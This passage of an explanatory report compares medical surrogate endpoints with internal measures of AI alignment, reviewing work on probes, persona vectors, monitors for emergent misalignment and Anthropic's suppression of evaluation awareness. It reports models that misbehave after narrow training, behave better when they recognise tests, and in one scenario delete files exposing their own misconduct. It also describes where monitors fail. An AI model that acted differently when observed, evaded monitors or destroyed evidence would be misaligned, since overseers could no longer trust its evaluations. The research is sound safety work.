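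Russo and Williamson also cite historical cases. In the 19th century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because germ theory did not yet exist to explain them. Many doctors doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, or that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, until researchers worked out the mechanism.

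The philosopher Howick (2011) draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. He argues that doctors would have saved many mothers and babies if they had acted on Semmelweis's results without waiting for an explanation. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) finds that some epidemiologists want to identify a mechanism before they infer a cause, while others are content to treat the mechanism as a black box.

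Having both kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In the 1980s, researchers compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen after menopause with 3,437 who did not, and followed them for ten years or more. The women on hormones had lower death rates from everything except cancer. There was also a plausible mechanism, because oestrogen seemed to improve blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. But a large randomised trial in 2002 suggested that hormone therapy increased deaths from heart disease and stroke.

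A warning sign in the earlier studies was that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered, which hormones are very unlikely to have prevented. The two groups must have differed in other ways, which could also have affected their hearts. Some researchers still think that hormones protect women in their fifties, and the trial mostly enrolled older women. Howick accepts that this might be true but points out that the trial showed probable harm in women over 60.

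Williamson replied to Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, and that a randomised trial could itself provide this evidence. This version is easier to defend, but Howick objects that it is circular to infer a mechanism from a trial's result and then count the mechanism as further support for that result. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous on several points, including how much evidence of a mechanism it requires.

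The weaker version is also little help to someone choosing a surrogate endpoint, who has to predict an effect on patients before a trial has measured it. Knowing that a mechanism exists isn't enough to make that prediction. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* notes that researchers can have strong evidence of the parts and activities through which a treatment acts, yet have no evidence from this that it works.

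### When is reasoning from mechanism good enough?

Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain or web of inferences that links a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome patients care about. He thinks it goes wrong for two main reasons, the first being that researchers rarely identify every mechanism a treatment affects. As an example, he reproduces a small part of a chart of human metabolism, which almost every swallowed drug passes through. The chart comes with 49 notes, and according to some of them, scientists don't know in what order a reaction happens or whether it happens at all in a given case.

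The second is that a mechanism may behave unexpectedly when someone interferes with it. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Drugs for epilepsy can cause seizures, for example, and drugs for irregular heartbeats can cause irregular heartbeats.

Reasoning from mechanism can mislead in either direction, as it has in heart failure. Milrinone makes a weak heart pump harder, which sounds helpful, but it increased deaths. Beta-blockers weaken the heart's contractions, so doctors used to avoid them in heart failure for fear of sending patients into shock. Strong trial evidence now supports their use. *Factors Influencing Internal Medicine Resident Beta-Blocker Discontinuation in Acute Decompensated Heart Failure* reports that some trainee doctors still withhold the drugs because of the old reasoning.

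Howick nevertheless thinks that mechanistic reasoning can be good evidence if it meets two conditions. Researchers must have established which mechanisms link the treatment to the outcome and how those mechanisms behave under treatment. They must also account for how complex the mechanisms are and how much their effects vary by chance.

Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe and makes breathing difficult. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Howick argues that doctors could conclude from this that radiotherapy would improve breathing, since a smaller obstruction lets more air through. A later trial found that it did, and he questions whether the trial was ethical.

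The conclusion is convincing, but the inference is about as easy as medical inferences get, because its last step is more mechanical than biochemical. Even in Howick's best case, the mechanism supports only the claim of benefit, and the evidence that radiotherapy caused no serious harm came from clinical studies.

In 2018 Parkkinen and colleagues published a guide to grading evidence of mechanisms. It treats the claim that a correlation exists and the claim that a suitable mechanism exists as separate, each needing support. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* sets demanding standards for showing that the mechanism exists. Ideally, researchers demonstrate each feature of the mechanism in several kinds of tissue and several species. They use different methods, such as drugs and gene deletion, to show that strengthening it and blocking it both have measurable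 effects. The effects should also depend on the dose, at concentrations that could plausibly occur in a living body.

### Testing the idea on two failures

The drugs in the CAST trial had a plausible mechanism, and these standards help locate its weakness. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) sets out the reasoning that led doctors to prescribe them. The first three steps in this table follow that account, and the last is an assumption that the conclusion also needs.

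| Step in the reasoning | Support before the trial |
|---|---|
| The drug reaches the heart | Absorption and circulation are well understood |
| The drug suppresses extra heartbeats | Doctors could observe this directly in patients |
| Suppressing extra heartbeats prevents sudden death | Patients with more extra beats died more often, but there was little evidence that suppressing the beats helped |
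| The drug does nothing else that kills patients | Little direct evidence |

The evidence was good for the steps that researchers had tested by giving people the drugs, but poor for the third and fourth, which mattered most. A strict grader could have spotted the gap in the evidence for the third step. The fourth is harder to grade because it is a claim that something does not exist. No number of experiments on extra heartbeats would have shown whether the drugs also made damaged hearts less able to survive another attack.

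This history is consistent with Russo and Williamson's thesis. Before CAST, doctors had evidence of a mechanism but no good comparison of deaths with and without the drugs, so under the thesis they should have waited for one. The thesis is harder to reconcile with what happened after the trial. The investigators concluded that the drugs had killed people but admitted that they did not know how, and almost everyone rightly believed them.

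According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, the philosopher Bennett Holman rejects the usual conclusion that the case shows statistical evidence to be better than mechanistic evidence. He sees it as a case of massive bias caused by drug companies' money. Commercial pressure may well explain why so many doctors were so confident, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning was wrong. A researcher with no financial interest could have made the same mistake about the same incomplete causal chain.

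Torcetrapib is a harder test because the evidence for its mechanism was better. The statin trials meant that the link from marker to outcome rested on more than a correlation. Torcetrapib still increased deaths, and its investigators could not establish why.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) lists biological plausibility, a clear link to the disease process, among the requirements for a good surrogate. It gives LDL as a marker that passes and HDL as an example of what can go wrong without such a link. The HDL example relies partly on hindsight, since raising HDL seemed plausible until drugs that raised it failed to prevent heart attacks. One of those drugs, torcetrapib, also lowered LDL, so the plausibility requirement would not have stopped anyone from trusting the drug.

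Looking at more of torcetrapib's effects on the body might have helped. The drug changed blood pressure, salts and hormones in ways that did not follow from its intended mechanism. These changes couldn't be used to predict how many patients would die, but they were a reason to suspect that the drug did more than its designers wanted. Knowledge of mechanisms seems more reliable for raising such suspicions than for showing that a drug is safe, though it can still raise false alarms, as it did for beta-blockers.

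### Carrying a result to a new setting

Relying on a surrogate for a new kind of drug is an extrapolation, and statistics alone can't show that it will hold. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from another part of drug development, where researchers use animal results to predict how fast a human body will remove a drug.

In an invented example from Mallillin and colleagues, the rates at which four animal species clear a drug lie close to a straight line when plotted against body weight on logarithmic scales (R² = 0.94). Extending the line to a 70-kilogram person predicts that 110 millilitres of blood will be cleared per minute. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970 millilitres, because there are only four points and a person is much heavier than any of the animals. Even this interval assumes that the line continues,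 and if people break the drug down by a different chemical route, the true figure could fall outside it. Mallillin and colleagues therefore treat the line as a starting hypothesis and recommend checking it against direct evidence about enzymes and other mechanisms.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has written most about how such checks could justify an extrapolation. He begins with a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result in rats applies to people, you need to know that the relevant mechanisms are alike in both. But if you knew enough about the mechanism in people to be sure of this, you wouldn't need the study in rats.

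Steel's solution is to compare the two only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which is much more likely to cause cancer in rats than in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to its effect in humans. All three species begin by converting the poison into the same compound. Mice then detoxify that compound very efficiently, but rats and humans don't, so the rat is the better guide.

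Howick, Glasziou and Aronson reply that the comparison relied on human data, which made the rats redundant and put Steel back in the circle. This objection seems too strong because, by their own account, the human data came from laboratory studies of blood samples, not from people who developed cancer. The samples and the rats were more informative together than either would have been alone, since the samples could show that humans process the poison as rats do, and the rats could show what happens to an animal that processes it that way.

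Their other, more serious objection is that Steel's method works only if researchers compare the right stages, and they may not know which those are. Comparing torcetrapib with statins only on cholesterol would have missed the drug's effects on salts and hormones.

Howick and his colleagues accept that mechanisms can sometimes show where a trial result won't apply. Benoxaprofen, a drug withdrawn in the 1980s, worked well in trials of people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have foreseen the danger without another trial.

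Thomas Fleming, whose talk the Institute of Medicine summarises, takes a position between the two camps. He said that decades ago researchers thought they needed better statistics to validate surrogates, but that failures since then have shown they also need to understand the disease and all the drug's effects, intended or not. He considered a complete understanding "almost impossible" for a complex chronic disease, so the best guide is still pooled data from many trials that measured what happened to patients.

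Fleming also explained why pooled trials alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a diabetes drug cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, as its effect on blood glucose predicted. It may have worked only through glucose, or it may also have had an unmeasured benefit and an unmeasured harm that cancelled out. The trial would give the same result either way, but the difference would matter if the next drug of this type shared the harm and not the benefit.

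An audience member asked whether testing many different kinds of treatment against the same marker would solve this. Fleming agreed that it would strengthen the case for the marker, but pointed out that cholesterol had seemed to have that kind of support before torcetrapib.

### The plausible mechanism framework

Some diseases have too few patients for even one trial, so researchers can't pool results from several. A genetic disease may result from a mutation found in only one known patient. In 2025 a baby known as KJ received the first CRISPR gene-editing therapy designed for one person, and regulators have since had to decide what evidence such treatments need.

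In February 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism framework" for therapies that correct the specific cause of a disease, mainly gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, where a randomised trial isn't feasible. A company has to identify the abnormality that causes the disease and show that the therapy acts on it or on something closely connected to it. It also needs good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, and has to confirm that the therapy reached and changed its target. For traditional approval, the therapy should also improve patients' outcomes, the course of their disease, or a biomarker already established as a predictor of benefit.

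The framework is therefore less radical than its name suggests. Lawyers at McDermott point out in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that it creates no new approval pathway and that companies still have to meet the existing legal standards. They still need outcome data, but knowing the mechanism makes a small number of outcomes more convincing. If 90% of untreated children with a disease die by the age of two, and five treated children all survive past that age, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100,000. This assumes that without the therapy the five would have died at the same rate as untreated children in past records, which might not be true if general care had improved. Knowing that the therapy corrected the cause of the disease makes such alternative explanations less likely.

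Knowing the mechanism matters much more when a company wants to add new versions of a therapy without testing each one in a trial. Patients may have different mutations in the same gene, and a gene editor can be adapted to each mutation. The FDA suggests that a company could test several versions together and then use the well-supported mechanism to add others. This is close to Steel's method. The versions share most of their parts, but each recognises a different stretch of DNA, so they could make different accidental edits elsewhere. Researchers therefore know where to look for differences, whereas with torcetrapib they did not.

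The muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen shows that knowing a disease's genetic cause isn't enough to make a surrogate trustworthy. The drug produced a small increase in dystrophin, and knowing the mechanism could not settle the dispute over whether an increase that small would help patients.

By mid-2026 the guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, was still a non-binding draft. In late October the FDA proposed more detailed rules for individualised gene editing. According to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*, they cover developing several versions of a therapy under one application to begin human trials. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, says the aim is a framework for approving therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease. The FDA (2026) also announced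 a broader rethink of how it reviews drugs for rare diseases. In November its acting commissioner wrote in *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* that the agency would use comments from a public meeting to shape it.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support the FDA's plausible mechanism framework for diseases with one or a few patients, but worry that it will spread to common ones. In their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they note that the draft requires companies to justify doing without a randomised trial, but that FDA leaders had written that the approach would also be available for some common diseases. The history of medicine supports their concern. Common diseases usually have many causes, which makes reasoning from mechanism less reliable, and they have enough patients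 for a proper trial.

### Are internal measures the real biomarkers?

Most of the surrogate markers that failed were measurements of the body's internals. Extra heartbeats, cholesterol, hematocrit and bone density all describe processes inside the patient, while the outcomes they failed to predict, such as death, were visible to anyone. This weakens the analogy between a behavioural safety score and a marker such as cholesterol, and with it the argument that the failures of surrogates are a reason to look inside the model.

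The AI counterpart of a biomarker may be an internal measure, such as a probe's reading, rather than a behavioural score. If a developer judged alignment training by whether it lowered a deception probe's reading, that reading would be a surrogate endpoint in the same sense as cholesterol. A behavioural test at least observes the kind of thing people care about. On this view, a developer who moved from behavioural scores to internal measures would be relying more on the kind of evidence that misled cardiologists.

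The argument is right about the definition, but the medical failures don't show that internal measures are worse than others. Researchers mostly choose surrogates they can measure quickly, and these are mostly internal, so most failures would involve internal measures even if they were as reliable as other measures. The best surrogates, including blood pressure and the amount of HIV in the blood, are internal too. Observing behaviour directly doesn't avoid the problem either. Milrinone improved patients' symptoms and their ability to exercise, which is about as close as a heart trial comes to a behavioural test, but it also increased deaths. It follows only that a measurement isn't more trustworthy just because it comes from inside the model.

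Defenders of internal measures can reasonably reply that a single marker is not an account of the mechanism. Doctors who measured hematocrit knew how many red cells a patient had, but could infer little from it about what else a high dose of epoetin was doing. A probe on its own has the same limitation. If the model never uses the information that the probe detects, training could change the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour. An account of the mechanism would have to explain how the model gets from its input to a deceptive answer, and predict what happens when someone interferes with each step.

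AI researchers are unusually well placed to produce such an account. The standards proposed for medicine ask researchers to strengthen a mechanism, block it, use several methods and vary the dose, which can take many laboratories years for one human mechanism. In a language model, researchers can do this by changing activations, as often and by as much as they like. Drug companies have no complete list of what a drug changes in a patient, but AI researchers can get a complete list of what alignment training changed in a model by subtracting the weights before training from the weights afterwards.

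These advantages help rule out markers that merely accompany the outcome, because if deleting a feature stops a model from deceiving people, the feature was more than a by-product. They help less when the outcome can also arise by a route that nobody has found. Suppose a model can deceive users through two separate internal processes. The first produces 95% of the deception in tests, and the second operates only when the model controls a large amount of money. Researchers discover the first and show, by every standard above, that it causes deception. A developer then trains the model until that process disappears. The internal measure looks excellent and the explanation behind it is correct, but the second process remains, and the training may even have strengthened it.

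This assumption, that the treatment does nothing else that matters, is the one that failed in CAST. A list of every changed weight doesn't remove the need for it, because the list contains billions of numbers and no explanation of what they do. Even Howick's chart of metabolism, which has 49 notes and shows how the parts connect, left out things a doctor would need to know.

How strongly an explanation supports a claim therefore depends partly on the claim. Removing a planted flaw from a test model is somewhat like correcting a single mutation. Researchers know the cause because they put it there, they can observe the untreated model as often as they like, and they can check whether the flaw is gone. A developer's claim that training has made a model honest in general is more like the one about torcetrapib. Dishonest behaviour may have many causes, and finding and fixing one is weak evidence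 about the others.

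## What have measurements inside models shown about alignment training?

Researchers have measured how training changes models internally, and some have compared those changes with changes in behaviour. The strongest links between the two come from experiments that deliberately made models worse, because these experiments need few resources and can be repeated many times. Evidence on training that improves models is more limited. In one important case, it suggests that part of an apparent improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

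### Correlation and intervention

Some of these results show only that an internal measure correlates with behaviour across many models, or across many stages of one model's training. Such a correlation doesn't establish that changing the measure would change the behaviour. Patients with more red cells lived longer, for example, but raising the number of red cells with epoetin didn't lengthen lives. Other results come from interventions, in which researchers strengthen, weaken or delete something inside a model and observe how it then behaves.

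Intervention is better evidence of cause, but it can also mislead. Pushing activations far outside their usual range can make a model misbehave simply because it is damaged, so careful experimenters compare the change with an equally strong random one. An intervention also shows only that an internal change can produce a behaviour, and training may have produced the same behaviour another way.

### How preference training reduced toxic text

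An influential early finding was that alignment training leaves the harmful parts of a model in place, and the model learns to bypass them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small, old model that readily produces obscenities. They trained a probe that detected toxic comments from the model's activations with 94% accuracy. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. When active, these vectors make toxic words more likely. They do affect behaviour, since subtracting one of them from the model's last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

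Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. After training, the model's toxicity score was 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but they were less active because many tiny changes elsewhere had moved the model's computation away from whatever triggered them. The researchers concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

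The stability of the toxic vectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because training barely changed any of the model's weights. The more important question is whether training reduced toxicity by making those vectors less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* In each model as it was before training, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-training averages and changed nothing else. If training worked mainly through those neurons, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as the full training did.

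| Model | Toxicity before training | Toxicity after training | Toxicity with only the 256 neurons changed | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The last column is similar to the proportion explained that statisticians calculate for drug trials, but it is stronger evidence because Yang and colleagues changed the supposed route directly, whereas a trial statistician can only adjust for it. A developer who judged this training by the toxic neurons alone would have missed at least three-quarters of its effect.

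The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons across the model. Slightly more than half of all neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others shifted towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity into the untrained models, they reproduced between 85% and 121% of the training's effect. This confirms that the shifts matter, but it doesn't explain much about how the training works, because copying the changes in half of a model's neurons largely repeats the training.

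More recent work suggests that alignment training does reorganise the parts of a model that produce harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight helps a model to write harmful answers. For a weight *W*, the estimate is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where *L* measures how unlikely the model is to write a given harmful answer. A strongly negative value means that setting the weight to zero would make the answer much less likely. The researchers set the most negative weights to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

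Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had prevented the model from refusing. Deleting random weights of similar size didn't have this effect. The models largely kept their knowledge and their ability to do mathematics and write code, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, were also needed for others, such as hate speech.

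Orgad and colleagues then compared models before and after alignment training. In models without it, deletions could rarely reduce harmful answers without a similar loss of ordinary ability. They also tested copies of one model, OLMo 3 7B, saved at each stage of its training. Harmful answers became separable from ordinary ability, beyond the effect of refusals, only from the preference-training stage onwards. The deletions are interventions, but the comparison between stages is correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of alignment training is hard to separate from that of more training in general.

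This revises the earlier picture but doesn't overturn it. After the deletions, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and further training largely restored the harmful answers, so much of the underlying knowledge remained. Safety training may change outputs without fully changing representations. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as a hypothesis to test for each model and intervention, which seems right given how much the results in the table differ.

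The effects also depend on the training method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six preference-training methods, using versions of the same dataset. They then measured how well a probe could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the two easier to distinguish, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to distinguish in two of the three models.

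On a general conversation test marked out of 10, Llama scored 6.33 before this training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO, even though DPO and KTO had opposite effects on the probe. ORPO lowered both measures, with the conversation score falling to 2.12. The test measures usefulness more than safety, and the comparison is only correlational. Still, a developer who used this probe as an endpoint would have preferred KTO to DPO with no visible benefit to users.

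### The toxic persona

Researchers have found a closer link between a model's internals and its behaviour in emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change responsible for the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder to break activations from the middle of GPT-4o down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran 44 questions through the model before and after harmful training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

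They then tested the top 1,000 features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They selected the ten features that controlled misbehaviour most strongly and examined the texts that activated them.

Researchers named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned versions away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. Together, these results are good evidence that the feature causes misbehaviour, because damage to the model could explain the first but is unlikely to explain the second. Some models trained by reinforcement learning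 to give bad answers also mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

The feature's activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes rose before the behavioural test detected a problem. This part of the evidence is correlational. It is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had selected candidate features whose activation rose in misaligned models.

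In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main result in four openly available models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant.

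Vetter and colleagues also tested where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The features are therefore more useful for identifying what controls the behaviour than for predicting which training data will cause it.

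Harmful training may do more than shift a model towards a villainous character. *Persona-Model Collapse* argues that it can also make the model worse at portraying distinct characters. The evidence is less direct than steering because it comes from questionnaires that models answered in different roles. If the argument is right, a developer who measured only the toxic persona would miss this second change.

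Orgad and colleagues found another reason not to rely on one measure. They reduced emergent misalignment by deleting a small set of weights before the harmful training, and the model still learned the narrow task. But deleting the weights the model used to answer harmful requests didn't reduce emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment and answering harmful requests therefore depend at least partly on different weights, so an internal measure of one could look good while the other got worse.

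### A monitor with seven directions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler way to find such directions, which they called persona vectors. To find one for evil, researchers have a model write pairs of evil and helpful answers, then subtract the average activations during the helpful answers from those during the evil ones. Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor, predict and limit how training shifts a model's character.

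Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the idea to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction, *d*. At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model during training, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated

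shift = (average activation now − average activation before training) · *d*

The internal measure consists of all seven shifts together. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, some harmful and some not, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the shifts. They then tested its predictions on 468 checkpoints from training on three other datasets. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met that definition.

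| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector detected nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but produced many false alarms. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so detection depends on which traits are measured.

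Nghiem and colleagues also compared the monitor's predictions with a separate safety score, based on 140 new prompts and a different AI grader. The R² was 0.827, and in 96.4% of cases the two matched on whether a checkpoint was dangerous. This shows that the monitor had not just learned the quirks of one behavioural test. The match was weaker for one model, Qwen, where the monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints that were dangerous by the safety score.

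The R² of 0.827 isn't comparable to the slightly higher figure for disease-free survival in early breast cancer, because the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, which combine just four models and three datasets. Checkpoints from the same run are repeated measurements of one treatment, like monthly blood tests from one trial.

A further experiment tested whether the monitor flags any training, harmful or not. The researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training shifted the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, yet the monitor rarely flagged it. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of checkpoints from the dangerous training and wrongly flagged 0.9% of those from the safe training.

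The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it needs no written answers or graders once calibrated.

The monitors were also less reliable under new conditions. The original ones were trained on runs that adjusted only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead, the monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, the same kind of monitor missed all of them without recalibration and 16.4% with it. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Surrogate endpoints can fail in the same way when applied to a new class of drug, but AI researchers can discover the failure in days.

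The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the runs was alignment training. The monitor can detect some kinds of training that make a model worse, but it may not show whether alignment training has made a model better, just as a blood test that detects poisoning may be useless for judging whether a medicine works. To show that these directions could serve as endpoints for alignment training, researchers would need many runs that were meant to improve a model and succeeded to different degrees.

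The evidence is also correlational. Nghiem and colleagues used steering to choose which layer to measure, but they don't claim that the monitor identifies the cause of misalignment. The trait names don't reliably indicate the cause either. The traits that mattered most differed from model to model, and the researchers recommend treating the seven traits as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate tests of honesty or power-seeking.

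### A marker of altered safety training

Testing whether a model's safety training is intact is closer to how a developer would use an endpoint. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared 14 openly available models. Seven were ordinary models trained to follow instructions, two had not yet had that training, and five were models that other people had altered to weaken their safeguards.

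The internal measure is how clearly a model's activations separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones, such as building a bomb and building a birdhouse. Messenger found the direction that best distinguishes the two groups, measured each request's position along it, and calculated

separation = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) / standard deviation

Models with greater separation tended to comply with fewer of 20 harmful test requests. The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to −0.83, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rank order, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Messenger also tested whether separation could be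 used to classify each model, using thresholds set on the others, and 10 of the 14 were classified correctly.

One failure involved a model altered to comply with harmful requests. Its separation was 5.45, well above the 3.5 needed to pass, but its compliance rate was 97%. Comparing its activations with those of the original model didn't reveal the alteration either. Messenger concludes that such methods can't detect these changes from activations alone, so a good reading cannot show that a model is safe.

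The deletion experiments help to explain this failure. Orgad and colleagues found that recognising a harmful request and answering it depend largely on different weights, and that they could impair one ability and leave the other mostly intact. Messenger's measure reflects recognition, and a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness

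The most direct internal evidence about a leading model's alignment training comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model did well on safety tests but often wrote that it thought it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares the internal features of the final model with those of a version from early in post-training (the later stages of training). On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features whose activation had risen most were related to fake or fictional content. More reassuringly, features related to harmful AI characters had become less active, which suggests that part of the improvement in behaviour was real.

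These comparisons show only correlation, so Anthropic then intervened on the model. It chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested and suppressed each one during the tests. Ten of the directions were features, and the other four were differences between the activations for two sentences, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario".

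| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model could delete files that exposed its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed one of the directions, it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested can influence behaviour, although Anthropic notes that the intervention might instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

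In a control experiment, suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which makes damage to the model a less likely explanation for the overall result. The control is less informative about the four directions built from sentences, because the researchers did not match the strength of those directions to that of the features. Some directions may also mix awareness of tests with ethical concerns, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

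Anthropic emphasises that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the first set of scenarios. But suppressing a single direction in Sonnet 4.5 reversed up to about four-fifths of the drop from 11% to zero, which had looked like a complete success. That was the worst result from 14 directions, most of which had much smaller effects. The comparison may also be unfair to Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers did not suppress awareness in Sonnet 4, which might have behaved worse too.

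Awareness of being tested explains much less of the improvement on research sabotage. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in a few percent at most, even when its awareness was suppressed. Suppression affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more than the final one, which also suggests that later training did more than help the model recognise tests.

The first set of scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so good results on it were weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic therefore also suppressed the model's awareness of being tested during its automated audits, which cover more kinds of behaviour. Some of the directions used to do this again increased misconduct, mostly by making the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. The researchers found no sign of deliberate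 deception. They suspect that recognising a test just leads the model to reason more carefully about its principles. A score inflated in this way would still overstate how well the model behaves in use.

Evaluation awareness has since become more common. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The card describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far. The mathematical limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use offers little reassurance here, because it is strict only when the model has almost no way to tell them apart.

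## What would an internal measure need to serve as a validated endpoint?

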